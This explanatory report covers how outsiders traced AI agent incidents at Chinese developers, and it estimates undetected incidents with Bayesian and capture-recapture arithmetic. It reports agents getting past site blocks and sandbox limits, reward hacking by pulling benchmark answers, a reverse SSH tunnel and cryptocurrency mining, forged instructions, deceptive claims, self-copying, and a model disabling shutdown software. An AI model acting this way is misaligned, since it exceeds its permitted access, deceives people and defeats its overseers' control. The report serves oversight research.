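An AI agent that reaches the internet leaves records on machines its developer does not own, and some of the owners publish them. In October 2026, seven volunteers used such records to find agents misbehaving in a Chinese company's tests. Days earlier, a Reuters review had found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself.

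### The fleet on Tencent Cloud

The volunteers belong to Swarmchasers, a group whose members mostly met at a hackathon in San Francisco. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 2,600 attempts by a large group of agents on Tencent's cloud platform to extract data from Alibaba's Amap. *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, gives the number of recorded attempts as 2,818.

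Each run had the mundane task of finding out what share of Amap's users arrived at each entrance to one place, such as a park, museum, zoo or hospital. One agent found that 71 per cent of visitors to Chengdu Zoo used the north gate, 23 per cent the east gate and 6 per cent the south-east gate. The researchers call the group a fleet rather than a swarm because the agents did similar work in parallel and there was no evidence that they communicated.

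Amap blocks automated visitors. The agents tried to get past the blocks by means that went well beyond ordinary browsing, but most attempts failed. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* reports that, of 2,372 attempts recorded up to 4 October, nearly half ended on an empty map page or a login prompt and almost a quarter on a blank page. Some attempts returned data, but the researchers could not tell whether an agent had read it or finished its task. They found no sign that the agents had entered private systems.

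| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September | First attempt on Amap that the researchers tie to the fleet |
| 4 October | Busiest day so far; Swarmchasers publish a preliminary report |
| 5 October | The fleet stops for about eight hours, then resumes |
| 7 October | Agents answer the researchers' questions |
| 8 October | Last recorded activity |
| 14 October | Swarmchasers publish the full report |
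| 16 October | Tencent acknowledges the activity |

The detection lag was six days, measured from the first attempt to the preliminary report. The full report came sixteen days after the first attempt. Detection was this fast partly by luck, because by the preliminary count, 1,810 of the 2,048 attempts up to 4 October took place on that day. If the hackathon had been a day earlier, the participants would have had only 238 attempts to notice.

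### How the researchers traced the fleet

The researchers found the fleet in the records of urlquery.net, a free service for checking suspicious links. A user submits a web address, the service opens it in a remote browser, and anyone can read the record of the scan. The agents used the service to reach pages they could not open themselves. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* gives the fullest account of what the researchers did next.

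The scans showed that someone was repeatedly requesting the same kind of Amap data, and they contained the programs the requester had written. The preliminary report counted 428 different programs, according to Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026). An ordinary data-collection script tends to rerun the same code, so this variety suggested AI agents that wrote a new program whenever the last one failed. The scans did not show who was running the agents. The researchers also found one Amap scan from 25 August, which they did not attribute to the fleet of agents.

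The programs sent their results to inboxes on webhook.site, where anyone can create a public address for receiving data. The site's public interface shows the internet address and software used to create each inbox. Of the 16 inboxes that the researchers could read at first, 15 came from Tencent Cloud, and a script had created 13 of those. The other came from Iraq and looked like the work of a curious person. In the full report, all 17 inboxes that the researchers tied to the fleet came from Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong, according to TechRadar's *'Thanks again for your help!'*. The internet addresses showed where the machines were but not who was using them, because anyone can rent a server from Tencent Cloud.

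Another weakness of public inboxes is that a stranger who finds the address can send data to them. One request, about Ta'er Temple, helped to rule this out because it reached an inbox one second after the inbox was created and 35 seconds before the address appeared anywhere public. Only the system that created the inbox could have known the address by then, so the request must have come from the fleet.

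The inboxes also logged nine requests that the agents' programs had sent from Tencent's Hong Kong servers, each carrying the name "hysandbox-ats". This was the name of a proxy, a server that forwards traffic for other machines and can add its own name to that traffic. Tencent labels its Hunyuan models "HY", but whoever runs a proxy chooses its name, so one of Tencent's customers could have picked this one. Tencent did hold a security certificate for web addresses containing "hysandbox", but those addresses led to servers in Beijing, outside the fleet's network.

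Another team's tests suggested that the fleet was not using the sandbox service that Tencent sells to the public, at least in its standard setting. If so, it was less likely that an ordinary customer was running the fleet. The Swarmchasers had not checked those tests. They also found that the agents' calendars pointed to an East Asian time zone, which fitted Tencent but also many other companies.

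By 5 October the evidence pointing to Tencent was strong but circumstantial. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) noted that no record identified the model or connected the activity to a training session. The fleet had appeared three days after OpenAI announced a pause in work on its most advanced models, but the researchers found no connection.

### Questions put to the agents

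The fleet was still running when the preliminary report came out, and one of the inboxes soon received a message that used the word "fleet", the researchers' own term. The researchers concluded that the agents had read the report. They then added text to the report that software could read but most people would not see. The text advertised a service that would fetch web data for agents, which the researchers actually ran themselves with the help of a Claude agent. A day later they had about ten messages, according to Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026), a Spanish translation of a New York Times report.

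At 22.21 Greenwich time on 7 October, the researchers asked one agent which model it was and whether it was communicating with others. Seven minutes later it replied that it was an automated research agent checking a fact on a public map. It later wrote that it ran in a restricted Tencent sandbox without direct internet access, but it declined to give technical details, citing security.

The reply and what the agents wrote about the services they had tried to use both matched the other evidence. This is weak confirmation, because the agents appear to have read a report that already described the sandbox and the services, and they could have repeated it. Outsiders were also interfering with the inboxes. One inbox contained a third party's note that cited the report and advised the operator to change its infrastructure.

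The agents did not identify themselves reliably. Some answered that they were Anthropic's Claude, and 211 of the first 2,048 scans carried the label "claude". The researchers compared the agents' code and writing with those of several models and found a closer match with Tencent's Hunyuan and with GLM, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. When they asked Tencent's Hy3 model what it was, it answered "Claude" in 29 of 36 trials. The researchers thought the operator had probably given the agents instructions written for Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself Claude Code. A less likely explanation was that the models had learnt from text written by Claude.

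### What Tencent confirmed

Until Tencent commented, the link to the company rested on internet addresses, a proxy name and anonymous sources, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*. In a post on X on 16 October, the company's AI unit, Tencent Hunyuan, acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but not deliberate targeting. It attributed the activity to evaluations of third-party models, not to its own Hunyuan models. 凤凰网's *腾讯云声明：AI智能体越狱事件属意外，与混元无关，已加强控制与监控* (2026) attributes the statement to Tencent Cloud.

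The proxy name had therefore led the researchers to the right company. If Tencent's account is correct, though, the name did not reliably indicate the model, because the Hunyuan team was testing another developer's. The comparison of writing styles fits that account if the model was GLM, but it also fits a Hunyuan model. Only Tencent, and perhaps the model's developer, has the records to establish which model it was.

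Tencent did not name the models, describe the purpose of the test or explain why the agents kept working for four days after the preliminary report. The agents may also have gone beyond Amap, because TechRadar reports that the fleet sought data from a cancer statistics dashboard in British Columbia on 30 September. It is also unclear when Tencent first noticed the behaviour. If it learnt of it from the volunteers, it had hidden nothing before 4 October, and the fleet was an unnoticed event rather than an undisclosed incident. The eight-hour stop on 5 October may have been a reaction to the report or routine.

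"Unintended" also needs some qualification. TechRadar points out that if a test asks for data that only Amap displays, behind defences that a sandboxed agent has no legitimate way through, the agent can hardly answer correctly without breaking the rules. The test's designers would then share responsibility with the model. But an agent can also report that it cannot complete the task. In Thorbecke's *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo*, Rowan Howard-Jones, a co-leader of the project, compares this to someone asking an agent for a bank balance but forgetting to supply the login details. The agent should not hack into the bank.

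Press accounts even disagree on whether the agents escaped their sandbox. Lianhe Zaobao reported that they did, while NDTV reported that they stayed inside. Both descriptions are defensible, since the agents' code kept running on Tencent's machines while the agents used outside services to do what the sandbox did not allow. Howard-Jones has suggested that companies agree on a common set of facts to publish after an incident. Publishing those facts might have settled several of these questions about Tencent's agents.

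### The same methods applied to OpenAI

Outsiders learnt of the attack on Hugging Face more directly, because the victim announced it. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI, the only organisation that held the agents' records, identified its own agents as the likely source.

Those records included much that Hugging Face could not have seen. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

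Thorbecke reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, later wrote that he sometimes wonders what would have happened if his company had not disclosed the attack. OpenAI might have found the intrusion in its own logs, but it is unclear whether it would then have told the public.

Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory, showed that outsiders can find agents even when no victim reports them. On 23 September 2026, eleven days before the first Swarmchasers report, it published an investigation based on the same scanning service, urlquery.net. Agents had used the service to extend their internet access while doing ordinary research tasks. Exame reports that they tried to exploit security flaws at three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the website Data USA and an Australian health statistics agency. Transluce saw no successful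 attempt but warned that the public records were incomplete.

It linked part of the activity to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. Investigators can compare later traces with an acknowledged case, much as analysts used the shelters at Jilantai to recognise the missile silos at Yumen. The Tencent fleet is now a similar but weak reference for China, because an operator can change a proxy's name in minutes.

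The two fleets took very different amounts of time to detect. Transluce uncovered months of activity by OpenAI's agents, whereas the Swarmchasers, who had the advantage of knowing that the scanning service was a good place to look, reported the Tencent fleet within a week. They suspect that there are "more undiscovered fleets all over the internet", and it would be surprising if the only two were those that used this service.

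### What model providers see

A company that runs a model as an online service can see what its customers ask the model to do. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. It published its findings on 13 November.

Hackers used Claude to attack roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. They told the model that it was working for a legitimate security company. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's report included no technical details that would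 let them check these claims.

An AI provider, unlike a victim, can read the instructions given to its model and see whether someone ordered the attack. Google, which monitors its Gemini model for misuse, reported in November 2025 that a hacker it linked to China had persuaded Gemini to help by claiming to be in a hacking competition.

In an AI incident in China, however, the model's provider would usually be the Chinese developer itself. Anthropic and Google can see people in China misusing American models, but they cannot see Chinese models misbehaving. Since September 2025 Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services, so it should have few legitimate customers in China whose agents it could observe. If a developer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's creator cannot see how it behaves.

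Hackers can also spread their work over several AI providers. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, published by the security company Hunt.io, describes a system called SecFlow that turned short objectives into tasks for specialised agents. It could launch agents built on Claude or on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and it could reach models through private connections as well as the providers' official ones. Each provider would have seen at most part of the campaign.

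Such campaigns also make accidents harder to recognise. A university in Asia that found an AI agent with Chinese-language instructions in its network would reasonably suspect an operator like this one first. A developer's test agents might leave the same traces if they broke in by accident, but the university would have little reason to consider that explanation unless the agents were doing something of no use to a spy, such as counting visitors at a zoo gate.

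### An open database at DeepSeek

Security researchers regularly scan the internet for machines left open by mistake. In January 2025, as DeepSeek's R1 model was attracting worldwide attention, the cloud security company Wiz examined the parts of DeepSeek's network that anyone could reach. Within minutes, its researchers found a database that required no password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' conversations with the chatbot, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems.

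Wiz told DeepSeek, which closed the database in less than an hour. Wiz published its findings on 29 January. The oldest log entries dated from 6 January, so if the database opened when the logs began, the data had been exposed for about three weeks at most. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, told Reuters that the database had been so easy to find that others had probably found it too. Nobody has shown publicly whether anyone else copied the data.

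An outsider could learn from an exposed database what an agent did during training, without help from a leaker or an intelligence service. But DeepSeek's exposed database held records of a public chatbot, and there is no sign that it contained anything about agents evading their controls. Wiz, which found the database, avoided running intrusive queries. A researcher who searched a company's logs for an incident could be breaking the law, and a responsible researcher tells the company before publishing, which gives it time to close the database.

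Since September 2021, Chinese rules have also barred researchers from giving details of an unpublished security flaw to anyone abroad except the provider of the affected product. In December 2021, China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division because the division had not promptly told the ministry about a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to its developers abroad. That case would probably make someone in China who found an open database at a Chinese AI company more hesitant to tell a foreign journalist.

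### When the traces stay out of reach

The Tencent fleet was easy to find partly because it was so large. Suppose each task has a 1 in 100 chance of leading an agent to a service that publishes its records. With 213 tasks, the number of places the fleet looked up on 4 October, the chance of at least one public record is 1 − 0.99²¹³, or about 88 per cent. With ten tasks it is about 10 per cent. This calculation assumes the tasks are independent, but agents that run on the same model tend to try the same things. In practice, a fleet may therefore leave either hundreds of public records or none, and any records it does leave will go unnoticed unless somebody looks for them.

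An AI agent leaves no traces on outside networks if its sandbox has no route to the internet. The tighter controls that Tencent has promised would make such traces less likely.

Traffic inside China can be just as hard to see. Both companies in the Amap case are Chinese, and so was most of the data the agents targeted. Foreigners could follow the activity only because the agents used services whose records anyone abroad could read. If the agents had gone directly from Tencent's servers to Amap's, or had used a service with private logs, the evidence would have stayed with the two companies.

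Alibaba must have had the most complete record of the attempts on Amap, but it declined to comment to Reuters. It had at least some commercial reason to publicise an incident that embarrassed Tencent, its competitor in cloud computing and AI. If Alibaba stays silent about failed attempts to read visitor figures, a smaller Chinese company is unlikely to announce a successful intrusion, which would reveal its own poor security. The reporting measures do not require it to announce one either.

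Victims outside China do not reliably disclose intrusions either. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, with the earliest intrusion in April, according to Anadolu Agency. The public learned of the intrusions from the developer rather than the victims, possibly more than three months after the first one.

Even published records give an incomplete picture. The Swarmchasers could read only some of the inboxes that the programs had used, and a scan record shows what an agent requested but not why. An operator that wanted to avoid detection could give its agents a private browser instead of a public one. Many companies will probably do this anyway because it works better.

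## What Chinese AI developers publish, and tests of their released models

Chinese AI developers publish technical papers about many of their models, and engineers who explain how they built a training system often mention what went wrong in it. Such a paper may be the only public record of an incident that never left the developer's network. Many developers also release their models, so outsiders can run them and look for similar behaviour.

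### What six developers have admitted

Colville read the technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026 and noted what they admitted. Most of the cases involve reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores an agent's repeated attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended. Colville's example is a boat-racing game that OpenAI researchers gave an agent in 2016. The agent earned points for hitting targets, so it circled a lagoon and hit the same three repeatedly instead of finishing the race. A programming agent can similarly score well by downloading a finished solution from GitHub.

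*The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, calls reward hacking an inevitable result of training a model for long enough towards an imperfect objective.

| Developer | What it has published about its agents |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Agents reached GitHub despite restrictions, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems |
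| Xiaomi and Z.ai | Agents used the network access their sandboxes allowed to look for answers outside the test |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early training; nothing about leaving the sandbox for answers |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 tried to leave its sandbox in a comparison of several companies' models; no data on whether it succeeded |
| MiniMax | Reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots; nothing about sandboxes |

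Alibaba's comparison also included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, but it also published its own model's attempts.

None of the papers disclosed an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing a security incident on an outside party's systems. The word "properly" matters because OpenAI's agents also first got out of their sandbox through an opening the developer had left. They used an internal package manager, a tool for installing software, which had permission to reach the internet. The admitted Chinese cases differ from the OpenAI case mainly in what the agents did once they were outside.

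Six developers are also a small part of the industry. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Some companies have made many of them, but most of the models come without the kind of paper that DeepSeek writes. Homeland Security News Wire points out that managers, and the officials above them, decide whether a paper includes a serious incident. At a company without a whistleblower policy, an engineer who disagrees has no safe way to object.

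### Misbehaviour as an engineering problem

DeepSeek's admissions come from *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the system that creates sandboxes for the company's agents. According to 凤凰网's *梁文锋署名！DeepSeek最新论文公开，交出Agent训练“焚决”* (2026), the system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, with more than 380,000 open at peak, and a single training job can start 32,000 at once.

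At that scale, an agent that crashes a machine or strays from its task disrupts everyone else's work, so the engineers had practical reasons to write about it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's paper on a model it trained with this system, lists the containment of misbehaving agents among the developers' main bottlenecks, along with the number of machines and the capacity of each. The developers write that they "frequently observe" agents attempting reward hacking or accidentally crashing the environment.

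The developers write "frequently" without giving a rate or dates. DeepSeek has used the same sandbox system for every version from V3.2 to V4.1, so the behaviour could have happened at any point over many months. The two English-language accounts of the forgeries also differ slightly. Colville writes that the model forged system instructions, while according to the Reuters review in The Straits Times, agents forged user requests. A reader can learn what kinds of things go wrong at DeepSeek, but not whether something went wrong there in a particular week.

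The press picked up the paper quickly because DeepSeek is famous and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was among the more than 130 authors. 凤凰网, a Chinese news portal, covered it on 23 September, four days after its submission, and led with Liang's name. DIGITIMES followed on 29 September with *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026).

### The ROME agent

A much more alarming account from a less famous team went almost unnoticed. *Let It Flow*, a paper by a team linked to Alibaba, first appeared in December 2025 and describes ROME, an open-source agent that writes and runs computer code. On page 15, in a passage about preparing safety training data, the team recalls being called together urgently early one morning.

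Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations. The engineers first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

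The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to it. In the most striking case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an external address. Such a tunnel is opened from inside a protected network and lets an outside computer connect back in, past a firewall that would block an ordinary incoming connection. The agent had also used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), neither action was requested in the agent's tasks or needed to complete them.

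The team attributes the behaviour to side effects of reinforcement learning. Another possible explanation is that the agent, while installing software from the internet, ran a malicious package that did the mining. The logs would show the agent starting that step too. The full logs might settle the question, but only the team has them. The passage gives no date, no count of the episodes, no owner for the external address and no figure for the computing power lost. Exaggeration seems unlikely, though, because a team that wanted attention would hardly have put the story on page 15.

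On 7 March 2026 Alexander Long, who runs the AI research company Pluralis, posted the passage on X. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* quotes him calling it an "insane sequence of statements buried in an Alibaba tech report". If the passage was in the December version, it had been public for at least nine weeks. Currency News' *AI spending money* mentions a January revision, and if the team added the passage then, it had been public for at least five weeks. The same article dates the firewall alarm to late 2025, but that date is uncertain because the article includes details that are not in the team's account. If the date is right, outsiders were slow to read the passage even though the team published it soon after the alarm.

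Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), published the same day, reports that the team had tightened its restrictions and changed the training, and that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment. Axios, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) two days later, described the mining as attempted, whereas the team had written that the agent diverted processors and raised costs. Reuters later found no evidence that the agent had established itself on the external computer or spread further.

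The ROME incident was technically disclosed when the team published the passage, but it went unnoticed because the title, the abstract and most of the paper are about something else. In the introduction, the team even credits its sandbox system with "strong sandbox isolation". Anyone searching for AI incidents by reading abstracts would have missed the best-documented one from a Chinese developer.

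### Two hundred documents

For a September 2026 review, Reuters journalists examined more than 200 documents, including university papers and technical reports, and conducted a dozen interviews. They identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits set for them.

Most of these were controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures. In one from March 2026, agents competed for customer contracts in a simulated tender after learning what their own product could do. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi K2 made at least one false claim in 88 per cent of sessions, and those running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84 per cent. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models produced similar results.

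In March 2025, Fudan University researchers reported another test, in which a system running on an Alibaba model came across information that its operators were about to replace it and, without being told to, copied itself to a different computing environment. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Reuters that such results show that "the ingredients necessary for an uncontrolled escape are present".

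Reuters found no evidence of an actual escape to the wider internet. Five days after Reuters published the review, Swarmchasers reported the fleet on Tencent's cloud. A literature search could not have found the fleet because nobody had written about it yet.

Some Chinese executives have a less worrying explanation for the lack of serious cases. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they run into incidents like the American ones. If he is right, the papers contain no serious break-outs because the models are not yet capable of one. Tests of released models offer a partial check on this explanation.

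### Z.ai's list of vulnerabilities

Developers can also remove information they have published. Z.ai kept a public list of security flaws that its model GLM-5.3 had found in software. The company said the list included only flaws that were already public. It later removed the list from its website, which now says the company will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases, Colville reports.

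The likely explanation is China's rules on software vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, which also restrict what researchers may tell people abroad. The rules bar anyone who finds a flaw from publishing it before the product's maker has fixed it, unless the authorities have first assessed the case. They also encourage people to report flaws to state platforms.

But if every item on the list was already public, the ban on early publication did not obviously apply. Z.ai may have been wrong about some items or wanted to avoid arguing with a regulator, or an official may have asked it to take the list down. Colville concludes that such channels are "at the mercy of the government", but he does not report that the government ordered Z.ai to remove the list.

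The list was useful to outsiders even though it did not record incidents. A model that finds flaws in other people's software might also find them in its own sandbox, and a dated list would have shown how fast that ability was growing. State databases record flaws in products but are not required to credit the model that found them.

### What a tester can learn from a released model

Outsiders can test a released model whatever its developer publishes about it. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, and a week later the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment it had carried out with Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running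 its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The testers also put K3 into a simulated company network of about 20 machines and told it to attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average and the strongest American models to step 28.5, but K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, whereas the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do.

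These results support Xu only in part. K3 was clearly weaker than the American models that broke out, but CAISI judged that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, unlike many real ones. The gap may also be closing. Open-weight models lagged by 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests, but AISI rated DeepSeek's V4-Pro about level with an American model released five months earlier.

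None of this shows what has happened inside Moonshot or DeepSeek. CAISI measured the models' abilities and safeguards, not whether a model does such things without being told to.

The Frontier Security test in August 2026 accidentally came closer to that question. Frontier was testing how well K3 handled defensive security tasks and had not meant the sandbox to let it reach GitHub. Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that K3 probed its surroundings, found the opening, copied the benchmark's official files from GitHub and searched them for the solutions.

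Frontier and the AI Security Institute, whose free software Frontier had used, disagreed about who was at fault. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, conceded that the sandbox leaked but said that K3's use of the leak suggested that it lacked other models' internal guardrails. The Institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users must configure the software themselves. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that Frontier itself expects any capable model with command-line access to look for such leaks, which weakens Singer's comparison. To show that K3 has less restraint than its rivals, Frontier would have to publish results for several models in the same leaky sandbox.

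The finding adds to Moonshot's own account, which described agents that crashed its systems but not agents that left a sandbox to look for answers. Since the released K3 went to GitHub when it could, versions in training probably tried similar things whenever a sandbox let them. An outsider cannot tell from this when or how often that happened, or whether an attempt ever reached someone else's server.

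Tests of released models can miss problems that developers fixed before release. After the mining incident, the ROME team wrote scenarios that tempted the agent to break rules and trained it on examples of safe responses. Someone who downloads ROME to look for the mining is therefore testing an agent trained to avoid it.

Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model released in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model, when warned that it was about to be shut down, disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, and in 2 per cent when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. If it behaves better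 when it does, the true figures are higher. Fangcun received no funding from DeepSeek and used only the public service, so foreign groups could run the same tests.

Rare behaviour is the hardest to detect. If an agent does something dangerous once in a million runs, a tester who makes 1,000 runs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it. DeepSeek, which uses 3 million sandboxes a day, would have about three cases daily if each sandbox held one run. Its engineers might also miss them, but the evidence would be in their logs.

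### Incident registries

Outside observers could look for AI incidents in China in public registries. The best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, and the AI incidents monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, usually with a link to a news article, and editors decide whether to accept it. The OECD's software collects news articles, groups those that seem to cover the same event and generates a title, summary and classification.

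The quality of an entry therefore depends on the article behind it. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) wrongly places Frontier's tests in the United Kingdom. An American company ran them independently, and only the software was British (Insurance Journal, 2026). In OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), the explanation of why ROME counts as an incident does not mention ROME. It discusses a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, deleted e-mails and AI-powered toys, which suggests that the software that wrote the entry worked from an article covering many cases.

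The OECD's monitor can also produce entries that don't correspond to any event. For example, it classifies a debate about whether Washington might take extreme measures against Chinese AI as a "hazard", under the title *AI Escapes Control in US, Sparks Security Fears*. A count of entries that mention China would include it.

The ROME entry is dated 7 March 2026, the day the press picked up the story, although the team's paper had been online since December. The count of incidents for a given month therefore partly measures how much journalists wrote about AI that month. If a Chinese company reports an incident only to the regulator, or censors keep it out of the news, the software has no article to collect and volunteers probably have none to submit.

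Some registries record test results. AVID (2026), the AI Vulnerability Database, has an entry for an older Moonshot model, Kimi K2, which failed a data-leak test on both attempts. Such entries do not depend on the Chinese press, but they describe weaknesses in a model and have the same limits as other tests of released models. A registry that also covered developers' technical papers could have listed ROME weeks earlier, if someone had read as far as page 15 of the paper.

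## What the absence of a report shows

For nearly all of China's AI developers, outsiders have found no serious incident. How reassuring this is depends on how likely outsiders would have been to hear of one.

### The arithmetic of silence

Let p be the probability that an incident of a given type happened in a given period, as judged before anyone looks for reports. Let d be the probability that outsiders detect and report such an incident if it happens. Assume also that nobody reports an incident that did not happen. Silence then has two possible explanations. Either an incident happened and everyone missed it, which has a probability of p × (1 − d), or nothing happened, which has a probability of 1 − p. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the probability of a missed incident by the total probability of silence:

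P(incident, given silence) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 30 per cent. If outsiders detect nine in ten such incidents, the formula gives 0.03 ÷ 0.73, so the absence of a report lowers the probability to about 4 per cent. If they detect only one in ten, it gives 0.27 ÷ 0.97, so the probability falls only to about 28 per cent.

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either one. The higher detection rate might fit a network AI incident on a busy public service such as Hugging Face, which keeps logs and has users abroad who would notice a breach. Even there, nine in ten may be too high, because the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not announce the break-ins. The lower rate fits an internal AI incident, because its traces stay with the developer.

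| Chance before looking | After silence, if outsiders detect 1 in 10 | After silence, if they detect 5 in 10 | After silence, if they detect 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 57% | 43% | 13% |

Two people who disagree about how often agents misbehave will therefore still disagree after a period with no reports, but their estimates will move much closer together if the detection rate is high.

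Using several methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. Five methods that each detect one incident in ten, independently of one another, would all miss an incident with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If all five found nothing, a 30 per cent probability that an incident had occurred would fall to about 20 per cent. But satellites, social media users and the owners of outside servers would all miss an agent that never leaves its sandbox, so the absence of reports from all three may be little more informative than the absence of a report from one.

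The absence of a report is also weaker evidence soon after the period in question. ByteDance's sabotage took about four months to become public, and the Reuters review of September 2026 came too early to find the fleet on Tencent's cloud. Suppose outsiders eventually hear of half of all incidents of some type, but only a quarter of those reports arrive within a month. After one month, d is 12.5 per cent, and silence lowers a 30 per cent probability of an incident only to 27 per cent. Once all the reports have arrived, d is 50 per cent, and silence lowers the probability to 18 per cent.

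The assumption that nobody reports imaginary incidents is unrealistic. If false reports appear in 10 per cent of periods without an incident, and outsiders detect only 10 per cent of real incidents, silence is equally likely whether or not an incident occurred. The probability of an incident therefore stays at 30 per cent.

### Estimating what every list missed

The detection rate is hard to measure because observers can't count the incidents they missed, but two overlapping lists of incidents can give an estimate. Biologists use the same idea to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. This is the Lincoln–Petersen method, the simplest form of capture–recapture.

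Suppose one list has 40 incidents and another has 30, and 12 incidents appear on both. The first list contains 12 of the 30 incidents on the second, or 40 per cent. If those 30 are a fair sample of all incidents, the first list has caught about 40 per cent of the total, so the total is about 100. As a formula:

total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are on neither. The combined detection rate is therefore 58 per cent. If the prior probability that an incident occurred was 30 per cent, its absence from both lists would lower that to about 15 per cent. These estimates are unstable because the lists are short. An overlap of 9 would have given a total of 133 incidents, and an overlap of 15 would have given 80.

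Public health researchers apply the method to much longer lists. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared two registers with 70,063 and 44,075 injuries at work, of which 31,189 appeared in both. The simple formula gives about 16,000 injuries missing from both registers, and the study estimated 13,522 after adjusting for workers' sex, age and country of birth. The adjustment matters because some kinds of worker may be more likely than others to appear in either register. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many fatal incidents none of them recorded and how many people died in those incidents.

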